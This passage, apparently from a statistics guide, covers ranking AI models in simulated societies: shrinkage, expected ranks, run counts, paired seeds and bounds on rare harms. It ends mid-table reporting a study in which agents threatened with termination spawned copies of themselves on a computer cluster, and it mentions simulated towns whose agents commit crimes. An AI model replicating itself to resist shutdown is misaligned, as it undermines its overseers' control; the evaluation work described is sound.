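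Pulling scores toward the average can change their order when some scores are noisier than others. *Rgbp* (Tak, Kelly and Morris, 2016) applies the gamma-Poisson model to deaths after heart bypass surgery in 31 New York hospitals. It assumes a statewide death rate of 3% and estimates r at 684, so the statewide rate gets as much weight as data from 684 patients at a hospital. The table shows three of the hospitals.

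| Hospital | Patients | Observed death rate | Shrunken rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 295 | 1.36% | 2.50% | 1.57–3.66% |
| 23 | 602 | 1.50% | 2.30% | 1.47–3.29% |
| 31 | 1,340 | 2.01% | 2.35% | 1.70–3.10% |

Hospital 8 has the lowest observed rate, but it treated fewer than half as many patients as hospital 23. Shrinkage moves its rate 70% of the way to the state average, compared with 53% for hospital 23, and the two swap ranks. Hospital 31 has a slightly higher shrunken rate than hospital 23 but the lowest upper limit of all 31 hospitals. Tak and colleagues consider hospital 31 the better choice of the two, but warn that the data don't account for how ill the patients were.

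Scores can also change order when they move toward different averages. The same paper looks at 18 baseball players who had each batted 45 times, so every score moves the same fraction of the way toward its average, 71.5%. The outfielders' scores move toward a batting average of .310 and the other players' toward .233. An outfielder who batted .244 therefore ends up at .291, ahead of a player in another position who batted .311 and ends up at .256.

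If each model in Business Arena has its own variance (σ²), pulling scores toward the average lowers the score of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which has the widest spread, from $188,500 to about $174,400. The order of all 15 models stays the same. If the same means and standard deviations had come from only five runs per model, Fable 5 would have overtaken GPT-5.6 Sol for second place.

### Three ways to rank

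A shrunken score is an estimate of the model's tendency, which isn't the same as an estimate of its rank. The two-level model also gives the remaining uncertainty about each tendency, a variance of R × σ²/n. From this an analyst can calculate the probability that any model is better than any other, and then an expected rank:

expected rank of model i = 1 + the sum, over all other models j, of the probability that j is better than i

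The third option is the probability that a model is the best. The table compares all three options for the leaders in Business Arena. The calculations treat the published standard deviations as exact and use the earlier estimate of τ². The five-run rows assume that the means and standard deviations would have been the same with half the runs.

| Model | Runs | Mean | Shrunken score | Expected rank | Chance of being best |
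|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | $188,500 | $174,400 | 1.6 | 60% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10 | $168,900 | $162,800 | 2.2 | 24% |
| Fable 5 | 10 | $164,200 | $161,100 | 2.3 | 16% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5 | $188,500 | $164,000 | 2.0 | 45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5 | $168,900 | $157,700 | 2.2 | 29% |
| Fable 5 | 5 | $164,200 | $158,300 | 2.1 | 26% |

With five runs, Fable 5 is ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol on shrunken score and expected rank, but GPT-5.6 Sol is more likely to be the best. GPT-5.6 Sol's results vary more, so its true tendency could be further from the estimate in either direction. A model can therefore have both a high chance of being best and a high chance of being bad, which makes the chance of being best a poor basis for choosing a safe model. That chance is still the right figure to check before calling one model "the safest". Even with ten runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro has only a 60% chance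 of being the most profitable model in this market.

Expected ranks are the best choice for someone who wants the most accurate ranks possible. *Targeted Parameter Estimation for Robust Empirical Bayes Ranking* (Henderson and Hartman, 2025) shows that expected ranks minimise the squared error in the ranks, and that sorting by shrunken score often does worse. The two methods can give different orders only when some scores are noisier than others.

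Van Houwelingen and colleagues recommend publishing expected ranks without converting them to first, second, third and so on, because the conversion hides the uncertainty. If the data can't separate 15 models at all, every expected rank is close to 8, and readers can see that there is no real order. Their data come from about 140 Dutch maternity centres, which used to receive rankings based on unadjusted differences between observed and expected results. So few babies born after 32 weeks died within a week of birth that the researchers call it hopeless to tell the centres apart by these deaths. Caesarean section rates separated the centres much better.

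### Where shrinkage can mislead

Most comparisons of simulated societies include too few models to estimate τ² well. With Business Arena's 15 models, the 95% interval for the variance of the means implies a single-run ICC between about 0.46 and 0.81, so a one-run score should move between 19% and 54% of the way to the average. With only four models and the same variance, the range would be 4% to 68%, which is too wide to be much help. If a negative estimate of τ² is set to zero, every model gets the same score, even though the data don't show that the models are equal.

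Hull and Kolesár mention one partial remedy, a correction that keeps the estimate of τ² positive. Another is the software by Tak and colleagues, which allows for uncertainty in the amount of shrinkage when it calculates intervals and can test those intervals on simulated data. It needs at least four groups when used with the normal model and an unknown average. Plugging in a single estimate of τ² is simpler, but it leaves out this uncertainty and may exaggerate the differences, as van Houwelingen and colleagues warn about their own method. For four or five models, it seems best to publish the raw averages with their intervals, along with shrunken scores for several plausible values of τ².

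Shrinkage doesn't require the models to be random draws from one population, so it can still be used when they come from different developers. An analyst can treat the tendencies as fixed numbers and let τ² describe how widely the models in this table are spread. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinkage still reduces the average squared error, a result that goes back to a 1961 theorem by James and Stein. Hull and Kolesár show that this also holds with unequal noise, provided the models far from the average aren't the ones with the noisiest scores.

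Business Arena seems to violate that condition, because the model with the highest mean score also has the widest spread. The formula therefore pulls the leader's score toward the average more than any other model's, even though its lead may be real. Hull and Kolesár describe versions that let the expected score depend on the amount of noise, but 15 models is a small sample for estimating that relationship.

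An analyst could also move each model's score toward the average for its developer, as with the outfielders. This might be more accurate if models from the same developer behave alike. But two models with identical results would get different scores because of who made them, and a new model from a developer with a good record would get an advantage it might not deserve. A public safety comparison should probably avoid this adjustment, or at least show the scores without it.

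The most serious objection for safety is that shrinkage can make a catastrophic model look ordinary. Suppose that the average model commits 100 crimes per run and one model's true tendency is 600. With an ICC of 0.626, that model's shrunken one-run score would average only 413. Hull and Kolesár give the exact point at which shrinkage starts to do harm. If z is the number of standard deviations τ between a model's true tendency and the average, the shrunken score has a larger expected squared error than the raw score when

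|z| > √(2 + (σ²/n) / τ²).

For a single run with an ICC of 0.626, the limit is 1.6 standard deviations. A typical table of 15 models may well have one or two beyond it. More runs lower the limit slightly but also make the error much smaller.

Shrinkage makes errors smaller on average but larger for a few unusual models. It therefore suits someone who wants accurate scores across the whole table, but not someone who mainly needs to avoid missing a dangerous model. If the goal is to keep the worst single error small, Hull and Kolesár write, "we would shut the door to shrinkage". In that case, the table should keep the raw average and its interval.

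### Choosing by the cost of mistakes

The right way to rank the models depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, which statisticians express as a loss function. Suppose a regulator wants to flag every model whose tendency to commit crimes exceeds some limit, and missing a dangerous model is four times as bad as flagging a safe one. If p is the probability that a model exceeds the limit, the regulator should flag it when 4 × p is greater than 1 − p, which means when p is above 20%. This is the same as ranking the models by the 80th percentile of each one's plausible tendencies and flagging every model whose 80th percentile is above the limit.

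Under this rule, a model with few runs can rank as more dangerous than another model with the same shrunken score, because its true tendency is less certain. Hospital 31 looked better than hospital 23 for much the same reason. If a model really is safe, its developer can improve its ranking by paying for more runs.

Other loss functions let the analyst leave some pairs unranked. Kline, Rose and Walters (2023) developed such a method in *A Discrimination Report Card* to grade large US employers. They sent each company up to 1,000 fictitious job applications with distinctively Black or white names and counted how often the company replied. The results for individual companies were too noisy for a complete ranking.

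In their method, putting two companies in the right order earns λ points, putting them in the wrong order costs one point, and declaring a tie earns nothing. If π is the probability that the first company discriminates more, ranking it as worse earns λπ − (1 − π) points on average. This is positive only if

π > 1 / (1 + λ).

When λ is 1/4, the penalty for ordering a pair wrongly is four times the reward for ordering it correctly, so the analyst should rank a pair only with at least 80% confidence.

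The ties have to be consistent. For example, three companies might have estimates of 2, 1 and 0, each with a standard deviation of 1. The first is worse than the third with 92% probability, but the probability for each neighbouring pair is only 76%. An analyst who decided pair by pair would tie the first with the second and the second with the third, yet rank the first as worse than the third. Kline and colleagues avoid this by choosing the grades for all companies together. Their method would form two grades in this example. If the middle estimate were slightly closer to one neighbour's, the middle company would share that neighbour's grade.

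The method sorted the 97 employers into three grades, or four when it also used information about each company's industry. The four-grade version puts about 5% of all pairs in the wrong order. The five companies with the worst grade contacted white applicants 22% more often than Black applicants, while the 11 with the best grade showed very small gaps. The grades lose a lot of detail, and their expected correlation with the true ranks is only 0.32.

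The same rule, with the same 80% threshold, divides the Business Arena models into five grades.

| Grade | Models |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 |
| 2 | Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Kimi K3 |
| 3 | Opus 4.8, Opus 4.6, Qwen 3.8 Max |
| 4 | GLM 5.2, Kimi K2.6, Qwen 3.7 Max, MiniMax M3, DeepSeek V4 Pro |
| 5 | MiniMax M2.5 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K3 are grouped together, even though the probability that Gemini 3.5 Flash is better is 81%, just above the threshold for separating them. Separating them would also mean separating GPT-5.5 from at least one of them, and the evidence for that is weaker.

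The grades put 86 of the 105 pairs in order, and about one of those 86 is likely to be wrong. The simultaneous rank intervals look far less informative, putting Gemini 3.1 Pro anywhere from first to ninth, because they guard against even one error anywhere in the table. The grades allow an occasional error, and they also depend on the assumptions that the two-level model is right and the estimated variances are exact. The grades may be enough for a buyer choosing among several models, but a company that wants to say publicly that its model beats a named rival needs evidence about that pair.

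## How many runs does it take to separate two average scores?

To show that one model beats another, an evaluator needs enough runs of both to distinguish a real gap between their averages from luck. The evaluator can calculate how many in advance from the smallest gap that matters, the spread of each model's outcomes, and the tolerated rates of false positives and false negatives. This calculation works for outcomes with a meaningful average, such as profit or the number of crimes, but yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a town collapses, need a different one.

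### Deriving the formula

Suppose that two models run n times each and that their outcomes have standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The difference between their averages then has the standard error

SE = √[ (σ₁² + σ₂²) / n ].

In a test at the 5% level, two average scores count as different when the observed gap between them is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Only 5% of a bell curve lies that far from its centre, so two equal models would wrongly count as different in 5% of experiments.

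If the models truly differ by Δ, the observed gaps scatter around Δ instead of zero. If Δ were exactly 1.96 standard errors, half of the observed gaps would fall short of the threshold, and the experiment would miss a real difference half the time. The chance of detecting a real difference is called the power of the test. For 80% power, Δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. This gives

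Δ = (z for the error rate + z for the power) × SE,

and solving for n gives the number of runs per model:

n = (z for the error rate + z for the power)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ².

With a 5% error rate and 80% power, the squared bracket is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. With 90% power it is about 10.5. Because the formula squares the spreads and the gap, doubling both spreads or halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

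Bjarnason and colleagues apply the formula to their coding agents, assuming equal spreads. With a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, the median in their experiments, detecting a two-point improvement takes 9 runs per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement takes 36. Raising the power to 95% increases the number of runs for a two-point improvement from 9 to 15.

### Two pairs from Business Arena

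The means and standard deviations that Pan and colleagues published for their simulated marketplace show how much the answer can vary within one table.

| | Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2 | Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in means (Δ) | $37,324 | $3,643 |
| Standard deviations | $31,759 and $30,921 | $31,759 and $50,974 |
| (σ₁² + σ₂²) / Δ² | 1.41 | 271.8 |
| Multiplied by 7.85 | 11.07 | 2,133.2 |
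| Runs needed of each model | 12 | 2,134 |

The experiment's ten runs per model were nearly enough to separate Opus 4.6 from GLM 5.2. If the published figures are the true ones, ten runs of each would detect the gap about 71% of the time. For Opus 4.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max, the chance is about 5%, barely above the false-alarm rate for two equal models. Separating these two would take 4,268 runs, while the whole experiment used 150 for all 15 models. The top two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, would need about 137 runs each.

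Simulated towns can require just as many runs. Separating the average scores of the two invented models from earlier, with means of 200 and 180 crimes and standard deviations of about 95, would take about 350 runs of each model.

These calculations treat the observed gap as the true one, which is risky when the gap comes from few runs. For Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2, the true gap could plausibly be as small as $7,900, which would take about 250 runs of each model to detect, or as large as $66,800, which would take only five. Someone planning a new experiment should therefore set Δ to the indifference margin, the smallest difference that would matter, because it doesn't depend on chance in the first ten runs. With a margin of $10,000 and Business Arena's typical standard deviation of $38,800, the experiment would need about 240 runs per model.

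### Small samples and many comparisons

The formula assumes that the evaluator knows the true standard deviations. They are usually estimated from the same few runs as the averages, so the test must use the wider t-distribution. At the 5% level, adding one run per model before rounding up approximately corrects for this (the more exact amount is z²/4, where z is 1.96). For Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2, this gives 13 runs each instead of 12.

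The approximation underestimates the number of runs needed when that number is small. The table by Bjarnason and colleagues lists one run per agent as enough to detect some large improvements. That is correct only if the spread is already known from other experiments, because it can't be estimated from one run of each agent. An evaluator with no earlier estimate of the spread needs at least three runs of each model, even when the gap is five standard deviations.

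Comparing many pairs requires more runs because the thresholds are stricter. With Business Arena's 105 pairs, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05 / 105, or about 0.0005. This raises the z for the error rate from 1.96 to 3.49 and the squared bracket from 7.85 to 18.8, so Opus 4.6 and GLM 5.2 would need about 30 runs each instead of 13.

The next table shows how many runs per model it takes to detect gaps of different sizes, in standard deviations. It assumes equal spreads, 80% power and a t-test.

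| Gap ÷ standard deviation | One pair chosen in advance | Any pair among 15 models |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 6 | 13 |
| 1 | 17 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 64 | 154 |
| 0.2 | 394 | 943 |
| 0.1 | 1,571 | 3,763 |

No single number of runs is enough for every comparison. Five runs, for example, are enough to separate averages that are three standard deviations apart, but are almost useless when the gap is half a standard deviation.

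The number of runs needed also depends on the task. Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, played ten open-weight models against each other in five two-player games, with 300 single-round repeats of each match-up. In every game, the share of pairs they could tell apart levelled off at about 150 repeats. They contrast this with question-answering benchmarks, where about five repeats make the estimates much more stable.

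The models were easiest to separate in a game where two firms choose how much to produce, with scores ranging from 7.8 to 48.9 out of 100. In Colonel Blotto, where two players divide their troops among battlefields, all ten models scored between 48.5 and 50.6. One player's gain in Blotto is the other's loss, so players who are all close to the best strategy earn nearly the same, and more repeats would mostly confirm that the differences are tiny. The figure of 150 doesn't apply to 15-day runs of a town, which are far longer than a single round of a game.

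### Paired seeds

An evaluator can sometimes get a more precise comparison from the same number of runs. If both models run on the same list of seeds, a seed that produces a hard world lowers both scores, and that shared bad luck cancels in the difference. Let ρ be the correlation between the two models' outcomes on the same seed. With n seeds, the variance of the average difference is

(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂) / n.

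If the spreads are equal, the variance of the difference between the averages simplifies to 2σ²(1 − ρ) / n, compared with 2σ² / n for separate seeds. Pairing then has the same effect as multiplying the number of runs by 1 / (1 − ρ). A correlation of 0.5 doubles the effective number of runs, and a correlation of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. A correlation of zero doesn't help, and a negative one makes the comparison less precise.

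Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, tested this in a simulated economy with 100 households and a government that sets taxes. The agents learn by reinforcement learning and don't use language models. Sharma compared governments that could pay everyone a basic income with governments that could not, using the same 22 seeds for both. Each government had one of three goals: high output, low inequality, or both.

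The table shows how the basic income affects the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1. Both columns of 95% intervals come from the same 44 runs, but only one accounts for the pairing.

| Government's goal | Correlation | Effect | Paired interval | Unpaired interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High output | 0.68 | −0.024 | −0.054 to 0.006 | −0.075 to 0.027 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.039 | −0.052 to −0.027 | −0.097 to 0.018 |
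| Low inequality | 0.91 | −0.034 | −0.049 to −0.019 | −0.081 to 0.013 |

The basic income clearly reduces wealth inequality under two of the three goals with pairing, but all three effects are inconclusive without it. The correlations for output were higher still, from 0.92 to 0.99.

The results for income inequality are weaker than Sharma's summary suggests. The text reports that inequality fell both when the government pursued low inequality alone and when it combined that with its other goal. The tables show a reduction only for the combined goals, and the interval for that estimate just reaches zero. When low inequality was the only goal, the estimated effect was a slight increase of 0.002, with an interval from −0.021 to 0.026.

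Sharma suggests that the correlations are so high because training settles into one of a few tax regimes, and the seed largely determines which one. Adding a basic income then makes only small adjustments within that regime. The seed in this simulator controls the starting conditions, the chance events and the whole course of learning.

### Why language models may gain less

Pairing cancels less variation with language models, because the simulator's seed usually doesn't control their random choice of words. In Business Arena, the typical standard deviation of $38,800 was measured with the world seed fixed, so pairing on that seed can't reduce it. In an experiment with many different markets, pairing would cancel some of the additional variation between markets, but not the variation between runs of the same market.

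The models' different choices also soon put the random events in the two runs out of step, for example when one agent takes an extra turn. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, warn that the correlation can then vanish or turn negative.

Their remedy is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "infection, person 2" in a simulated epidemic, instead of taking the next number in a sequence. Skipping one event then leaves the random numbers for all the others unchanged. The designer still has to decide which events count as the same. For example, a theft in a simulated town could be labeled by its thief and victim, or as the thief's first attempt of the day, regardless of the victim.

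In *Luck Is Not Skill*, Sakib (2026) used this kind of labelling to measure the correlation for a language-model agent. The agent, a model with two billion parameters, handled customer requests in a simulated back office where about a quarter of its tool calls could fail or return faulty data. Sakib drew eight schedules of faults for each of 16 tasks and had the agent attempt the task eight times under each schedule. The schedule explained 33% to 38% of the variance in the agent's reward before training and 44% to 53% after.

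These shares equal the correlation between two runs under the same schedule, so pairing would be as useful as making 1.5 to 1.6 times as many runs before training and 1.8 to 2.1 times as many afterwards. These figures probably overstate the benefit of pairing when comparing two models, because Sakib chose the faults so that luck would matter and because the same model made both runs. Two different models may react differently to the same fault.

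The evaluator can also use the same random numbers to choose both models' words. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*. They used a sampling method that adds a random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. When the random numbers are shared, two models that assign the same probabilities choose the same token, and similar models often do.

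For two Llama models with one and three billion parameters, this reduced the number of samples needed on computer-science questions by 40%. For very similar models, such as compressed versions of the same one, the reduction reached 75%. When the models were very different, the correlation was essentially zero. The method also requires the models' token probabilities and a shared vocabulary, so an outside evaluator could hardly use it to compare Claude with Gemini. Long simulations make it harder to use as well, because two models given different histories have different probabilities even if they started out alike.

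Detecting a gap of half a standard deviation takes 64 runs of each model if the models use different seeds. Running both models on the same seeds reduces this to about 43 if the correlation between their scores is 0.35, near the lower end of Sakib's range, and to about 22 if it is 0.68, the lowest value in Sharma's simulation. Using the same seeds takes little extra effort, so it is worth doing even if the benefit is uncertain. However, a tenfold reduction in runs is not a safe assumption until the correlation has been measured. Even 22 seeds give only a rough estimate of the correlation. The 95% interval around Sharma's 0.68 is about 0.36 to 0.86, which corresponds to a 1.6-fold to 7-fold reduction in runs.

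Paired experiments can also turn out much smaller than planned. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a study of planning with incomplete information, describes a protocol with 300 shared seeds per environment and three language-model samples for each, but its main results use 40 seeds with one sample each. When the budget is limited, it is usually better to run each model once on many seeds than several times on a few. Some worlds suit one model better than the other, and only new seeds average out that difference.

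The seed is then the unit of analysis, since each seed contributes one difference between the models. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, applies an exact test to such differences. If two models were equal, each difference would be as likely to favour one as the other. The test flips the signs of the differences in every possible way and counts how often the total is at least as large as the observed one.

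With n pairs there are 2ⁿ ways to flip the signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2 / 2ⁿ. Reaching the 5% level takes at least six pairs, because five give a p-value of 2 / 32, or 0.0625, even if the same model wins every time. The study also applies Holm's correction within groups of related tests. In a group of 15, the strictest threshold is 0.0033, which requires at least ten pairs.

### Spending runs where they help most

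Giving every model the same number of runs is simple but often wasteful, because some comparisons are clear after only a few runs. Researchers who use simulations to choose among designs for factories or supply networks face the same problem, which they call ranking and selection. *Review on Ranking and Selection* (Hong, Fan and Luo, 2020) divides the methods into fixed-precision procedures, which run until they reach a required reliability, and fixed-budget procedures, which make the best use of a given number of runs. *Economics of Selection in Ranking & Selection* (2026) adds procedures that weigh the cost of more runs against the likely loss from a wrong choice, without a required reliability or a fixed number of runs.

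Many fixed-precision procedures use an indifference zone, an idea from a 1954 paper by the statistician Robert Bechhofer. They guarantee that the chance of selecting the best option is at least 1 − α whenever it leads all the others by at least δ. If the lead is smaller, the evaluator is assumed not to mind which of the close options is selected.

Business Arena can show what such a guarantee costs. Suppose that an evaluator wants a 95% chance of selecting the best of the 15 models if it leads by at least $20,000. There are 14 rivals, so each may have at most a 0.36% chance of overtaking the best model, which corresponds to a z of 2.69. One way to achieve this is to give each model

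nᵢ = 2 × 2.69² × σᵢ² / δ²

runs, so that erratic models get more. Taking the published standard deviations as exact, Gemini 3.1 Pro needs 161 runs and the much steadier GPT-5.5 only 13. The total is about 820 runs. If all 15 models shared these runs equally, the comparisons involving Gemini 3.1 Pro would miss the required reliability.

The best-known fixed-budget method is optimal computing budget allocation. It begins with a small batch of runs for every model and estimates each mean and standard deviation. If Δᵢ is how far model i trails the current leader, the method divides further runs among the trailing models in proportion to

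(σᵢ / Δᵢ)².

A trailing model gets more runs the closer its average score is to the leader's and the more its scores vary. The leader takes part in every comparison, so it gets a larger share, σ_leader × √(Σ(Nᵢ / σᵢ)²), where Nᵢ is the number of runs for trailing model i and σ is the standard deviation of a model's scores. After each batch, the evaluator updates the estimates and recalculates the shares.

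Applied to Business Arena's published results, the rule would give about 75 of the next 150 runs to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 47 to GPT-5.6 Sol, 16 to Fable 5 and 12 to the other 12 models combined. Equal allocation would give those 12 models 120 runs, although none of them is likely to be the best.

The method depends on its first estimates. An unlucky first batch of runs can make the best model look so bad that it hardly gets another run. *Analyzing and provably improving fixed budget ranking and selection algorithms* (2018) proves that if the first batch stays at a fixed size, the chance of a wrong choice falls more slowly than exponentially as the budget grows. A first batch that grows with the budget gives more protection. The method's original derivation also assumes normally distributed outcomes and approximates the chance of a correct choice, as *Optimal Computing Budget Allocation for Data-driven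 Ranking and Selection* (2022) notes.

A selection procedure suits a buyer who has to pick one model. It is less suitable as evidence for a public claim, because it always produces a winner, even if all the models are equal. It also leaves most of the league table poorly measured, as the 12 runs for 12 models show. A safety evaluator who cares more about the worst model than the best can use the same rule to concentrate runs at the bottom of the table.

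### Stopping when a difference appears

False claims become much more common when an evaluator tries to save money by checking the results after every few runs and stopping as soon as an ordinary significance test finds a difference. If the two models are equal, each check is another opportunity for random variation to push the gap over the threshold. The evaluator stops the first time this happens, without doing the later runs that might have closed the gap.

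If the two models are equal and each check uses the 5% level, the chance of finding a false difference rises to about 8% with two equally spaced checks, 14% with five, 19% with ten and 37% with 100. An evaluator who kept adding runs and checking would eventually find a statistically significant difference between any two equal models. Early stopping also exaggerates real differences, because the experiment tends to end when chance has widened the gap.

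A simple solution is to fix the number of checks in advance and divide the error rate among them. With five checks at the 1% level, the total chance of a false difference can't exceed 5%, because the chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the separate chances. The exact threshold for five equally spaced checks is slightly higher, about 1.6%, because later checks reuse the runs from earlier ones. Testing at the 1% level raises the squared bracket in the sample-size formula from 7.85 to 11.7, so an experiment that reaches the last check needs up to 49% more runs, though a large gap will usually end it much sooner.

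The evaluator can also use early runs to set the total number of runs, without looking at which model is ahead. The evaluator first runs each model perhaps ten times to estimate the standard deviations, then calculates the total from the sample-size formula, using an indifference margin fixed beforehand. The evaluator compares the averages only after completing all those runs. This rule favors neither model when outcomes are normally distributed, because the spread of a sample is then unrelated to whether its average is too high or too low. The rule is less safe for crime counts, because a run with many crimes raises both the average and the spread.

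## How many runs does it take when the harm is rare or a whole society collapses?

When a simulated society tends either to survive intact or to collapse, the average number of survivors can be one that no run produces. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) had five agents, all running on the same model, share a fishery for up to 12 rounds. The remaining fish double each round until the lake is full, so overfishing can destroy the stock, and agents that can't cover their needs starve. In the version where fish were plentiful and agents couldn't pass laws, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 3.0 survivors over five runs. All five agents reached the end in three of those runs. In the other two, the fishery collapsed early, which Rehm counts as no survivors.

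When the outcome is a collapse or a serious harm, it is more useful to record whether it happened in each run and estimate its probability. The calculations differ from those for average scores.

### What a clean record rules out

If a harm occurs in each run with probability p, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

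p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If the true probability were any higher, n clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time.

| Clean runs | Upper limit on the probability of harm per run |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | just under 5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |

The Claude town in Emergence World had no crimes in its one published run. By this standard, that result is still consistent with crime in 94% of such runs. If the unpublished repeats brought the total to five runs, all without crime, the upper limit on that share would be 45%. But Akkil and colleagues say only that the numbers varied between runs, so other runs of the Claude town may have included crimes. Counting the 15 crime-free days as separate trials would lower the limit to 18%, but days within one run aren't independent.

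For more than about 30 clean runs, the limit is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The statistician Hanley described this "rule of three" in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a note on surgical complications, recommends it to every practising surgeon. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* notes that another error rate α can replace the 0.05 in the exact formula. To say that four models all have a harm rate below 5%, with a 5% chance of any error, an evaluator can set α to 0.0125 for each, which takes 86 clean runs per model instead of 59.

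An evaluator has to fix the number of runs in advance. Someone who starts counting again after every failure will eventually get 59 clean runs in a row from almost any model. With a true harm rate of 5%, this takes about 390 runs on average. An evaluator who wants to allow for one failure can plan for 93 runs, because one failure in 93 also puts the upper limit on the harm rate just under 5%.

A clean record also depends on what the evaluator looked for. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends asking how thoroughly a study searched for harm, how many patients it followed and for how long. Emergence World's crime count leaves out threats and failed attempts, so a town could have a clean record even if its agents repeatedly tried and failed to rob each other. The GPT-5-mini town had only two crimes, but all its agents died within seven days, which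 left less time for crime.

The upper limit is not a best guess, since few people would expect crimes in 95% of the Claude town's runs. A Bayesian analysis gives a best guess by combining the runs with a prior, which describes what the analyst believed beforehand. With few runs, the result can depend heavily on the prior. After five clean runs, a prior that treats all probabilities as equally likely gives an expected harm rate of 14%, while another common "uninformative" choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 8%.

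In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002) recommend basing the prior on whatever evidence is available. For a simulated town, this could include results for earlier versions of the model. They also warn that cautious upper limits can lead to bad decisions later. For example, a model with no harm in ten runs has an upper limit of 26%, while one with harm in 15 of 100 runs has a limit of about 22%, so choosing the model with the lower limit would mean choosing the one known to cause harm.

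### Comparing two yes-or-no records

Fisher's exact test compares two models' yes-or-no outcomes without assuming a bell curve. It takes the total number of collapses as given and counts the ways they could have been distributed among the runs. Suppose two models have five runs each, and one model's society collapses in all five while the other's never does. Only two of the 252 ways to choose five of the ten runs assign all the collapses to one model, so the p-value is 2/252, or 0.008.

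With one run of each model, the p-value for a complete split is 1, so the test provides no evidence of a difference. The p-value is 0.10 with three runs each and 0.029 with four. Four models form six pairs, so the strictest corrected threshold is 0.05/6, or 0.0083, which a complete split just meets with five runs each. If the second model's society also collapses in one of its five runs, the p-value rises to 0.048 and no longer meets that threshold.

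Rehm's fishery produced a complete split between two models. In the version with plenty of fish and no laws, all five GPT-5.4 Mini groups lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving, and none of the five Claude Haiku 4.5 groups did. This would be convincing if Rehm had planned to compare only these two models. But the experiment had eight models, and comparing all 28 pairs lowers the significance threshold to 0.0018. A complete split would need seven runs of each model to meet that threshold.

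A model's ranking also depends on how collapse is defined. Groups running on Mistral Large 3 lost at least one agent to starvation in all five runs, but always had a survivor. Mistral Large 3 therefore did as badly as Claude Haiku 4.5 if any starvation counts as a failure, but as well as GPT-5.4 Mini if only the loss of the whole group counts. An evaluator should choose the definition before seeing the results.

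If the runs share seeds, McNemar's test can compare them in pairs. It ignores pairs with the same outcome and tests whether the rest split more unevenly than chance would explain. Rehm used it to test whether the power to pass laws helped groups survive. Over eight models and five seeds, the share of groups that lasted without starvation rose from 52.5% to 75%. Only the group with laws succeeded in 12 pairs, and only the group without them in three, for a p-value of 0.035. Correcting for six comparisons raised the p-value to 0.21, so 40 pairs were not enough to confirm a difference of 22.5 percentage points. *The Energy Society* (2026), another simulation of agents under survival pressure, also uses five seeds per setting and advises caution about small differences.

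For rare harms, the sample-size formula for averages still gives a good first estimate. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), so telling a harm rate of 2% from one of 5%, with a 5% error rate and 80% power, takes about

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.95) / 0.03² = 586

runs of each model. Fisher's test is more cautious and needs about 650. The next table gives the number for other pairs of rates.

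| True rates of harm | Runs of each model with Fisher's test |
|---|---|
| 0% and 100% | 4 |
| 10% and 90% | 7 |
| 20% and 80% | 12 |
| 10% and 50% | about 24 |
| 2% and 5% | about 650 |
| 1% and 2% | about 2,500 |

A handful of runs can therefore show that one model's society nearly always collapses and another's nearly always survives, but not that a model with a 2% risk is safer than one with a 5% risk. The five Emergence World towns averaged about 14,000 actions each, so running two models 650 times each would take about 18 million actions.

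### Counts that come in bursts

Crime counts give more detail than a record of whether any crime occurred, but one feud can produce a hundred assaults. Suppose a town averages two feuds per run, the feuds start independently, and each leads to exactly 100 assaults. The number of feuds follows a Poisson distribution, so its variance is also 2. Multiplying every count by 100 multiplies the variance by 100², so the number of assaults has a mean of 200 and a variance of 20,000. An analyst who treated every assault as independent would assume a variance of only 200 and get a confidence interval ten times too narrow.

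This town would also have no feuds in about 14% of its runs, and those runs would look peaceful even though the average is 200 assaults per run.

In Emergence World's mixed town, Flora and Mira, two agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, committed 216 of the 237 crimes in the agent-by-agent breakdown. A third agent running on the same model committed only three.

Bursts can occur even when an agent works alone. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) gave each agent control of a computer cluster where it could start copies of itself. The agent had to handle heavy traffic in one setting and faced a threat of termination in the other. The table shows the number of copies per trial, over ten trials of each model.

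| Model | Heavy traffic: mean (standard deviation) | Threat: mean (standard deviation) | Threat: variance ÷ mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 2.3 (0.5) | 9.0 (8.9) | 8.7 |
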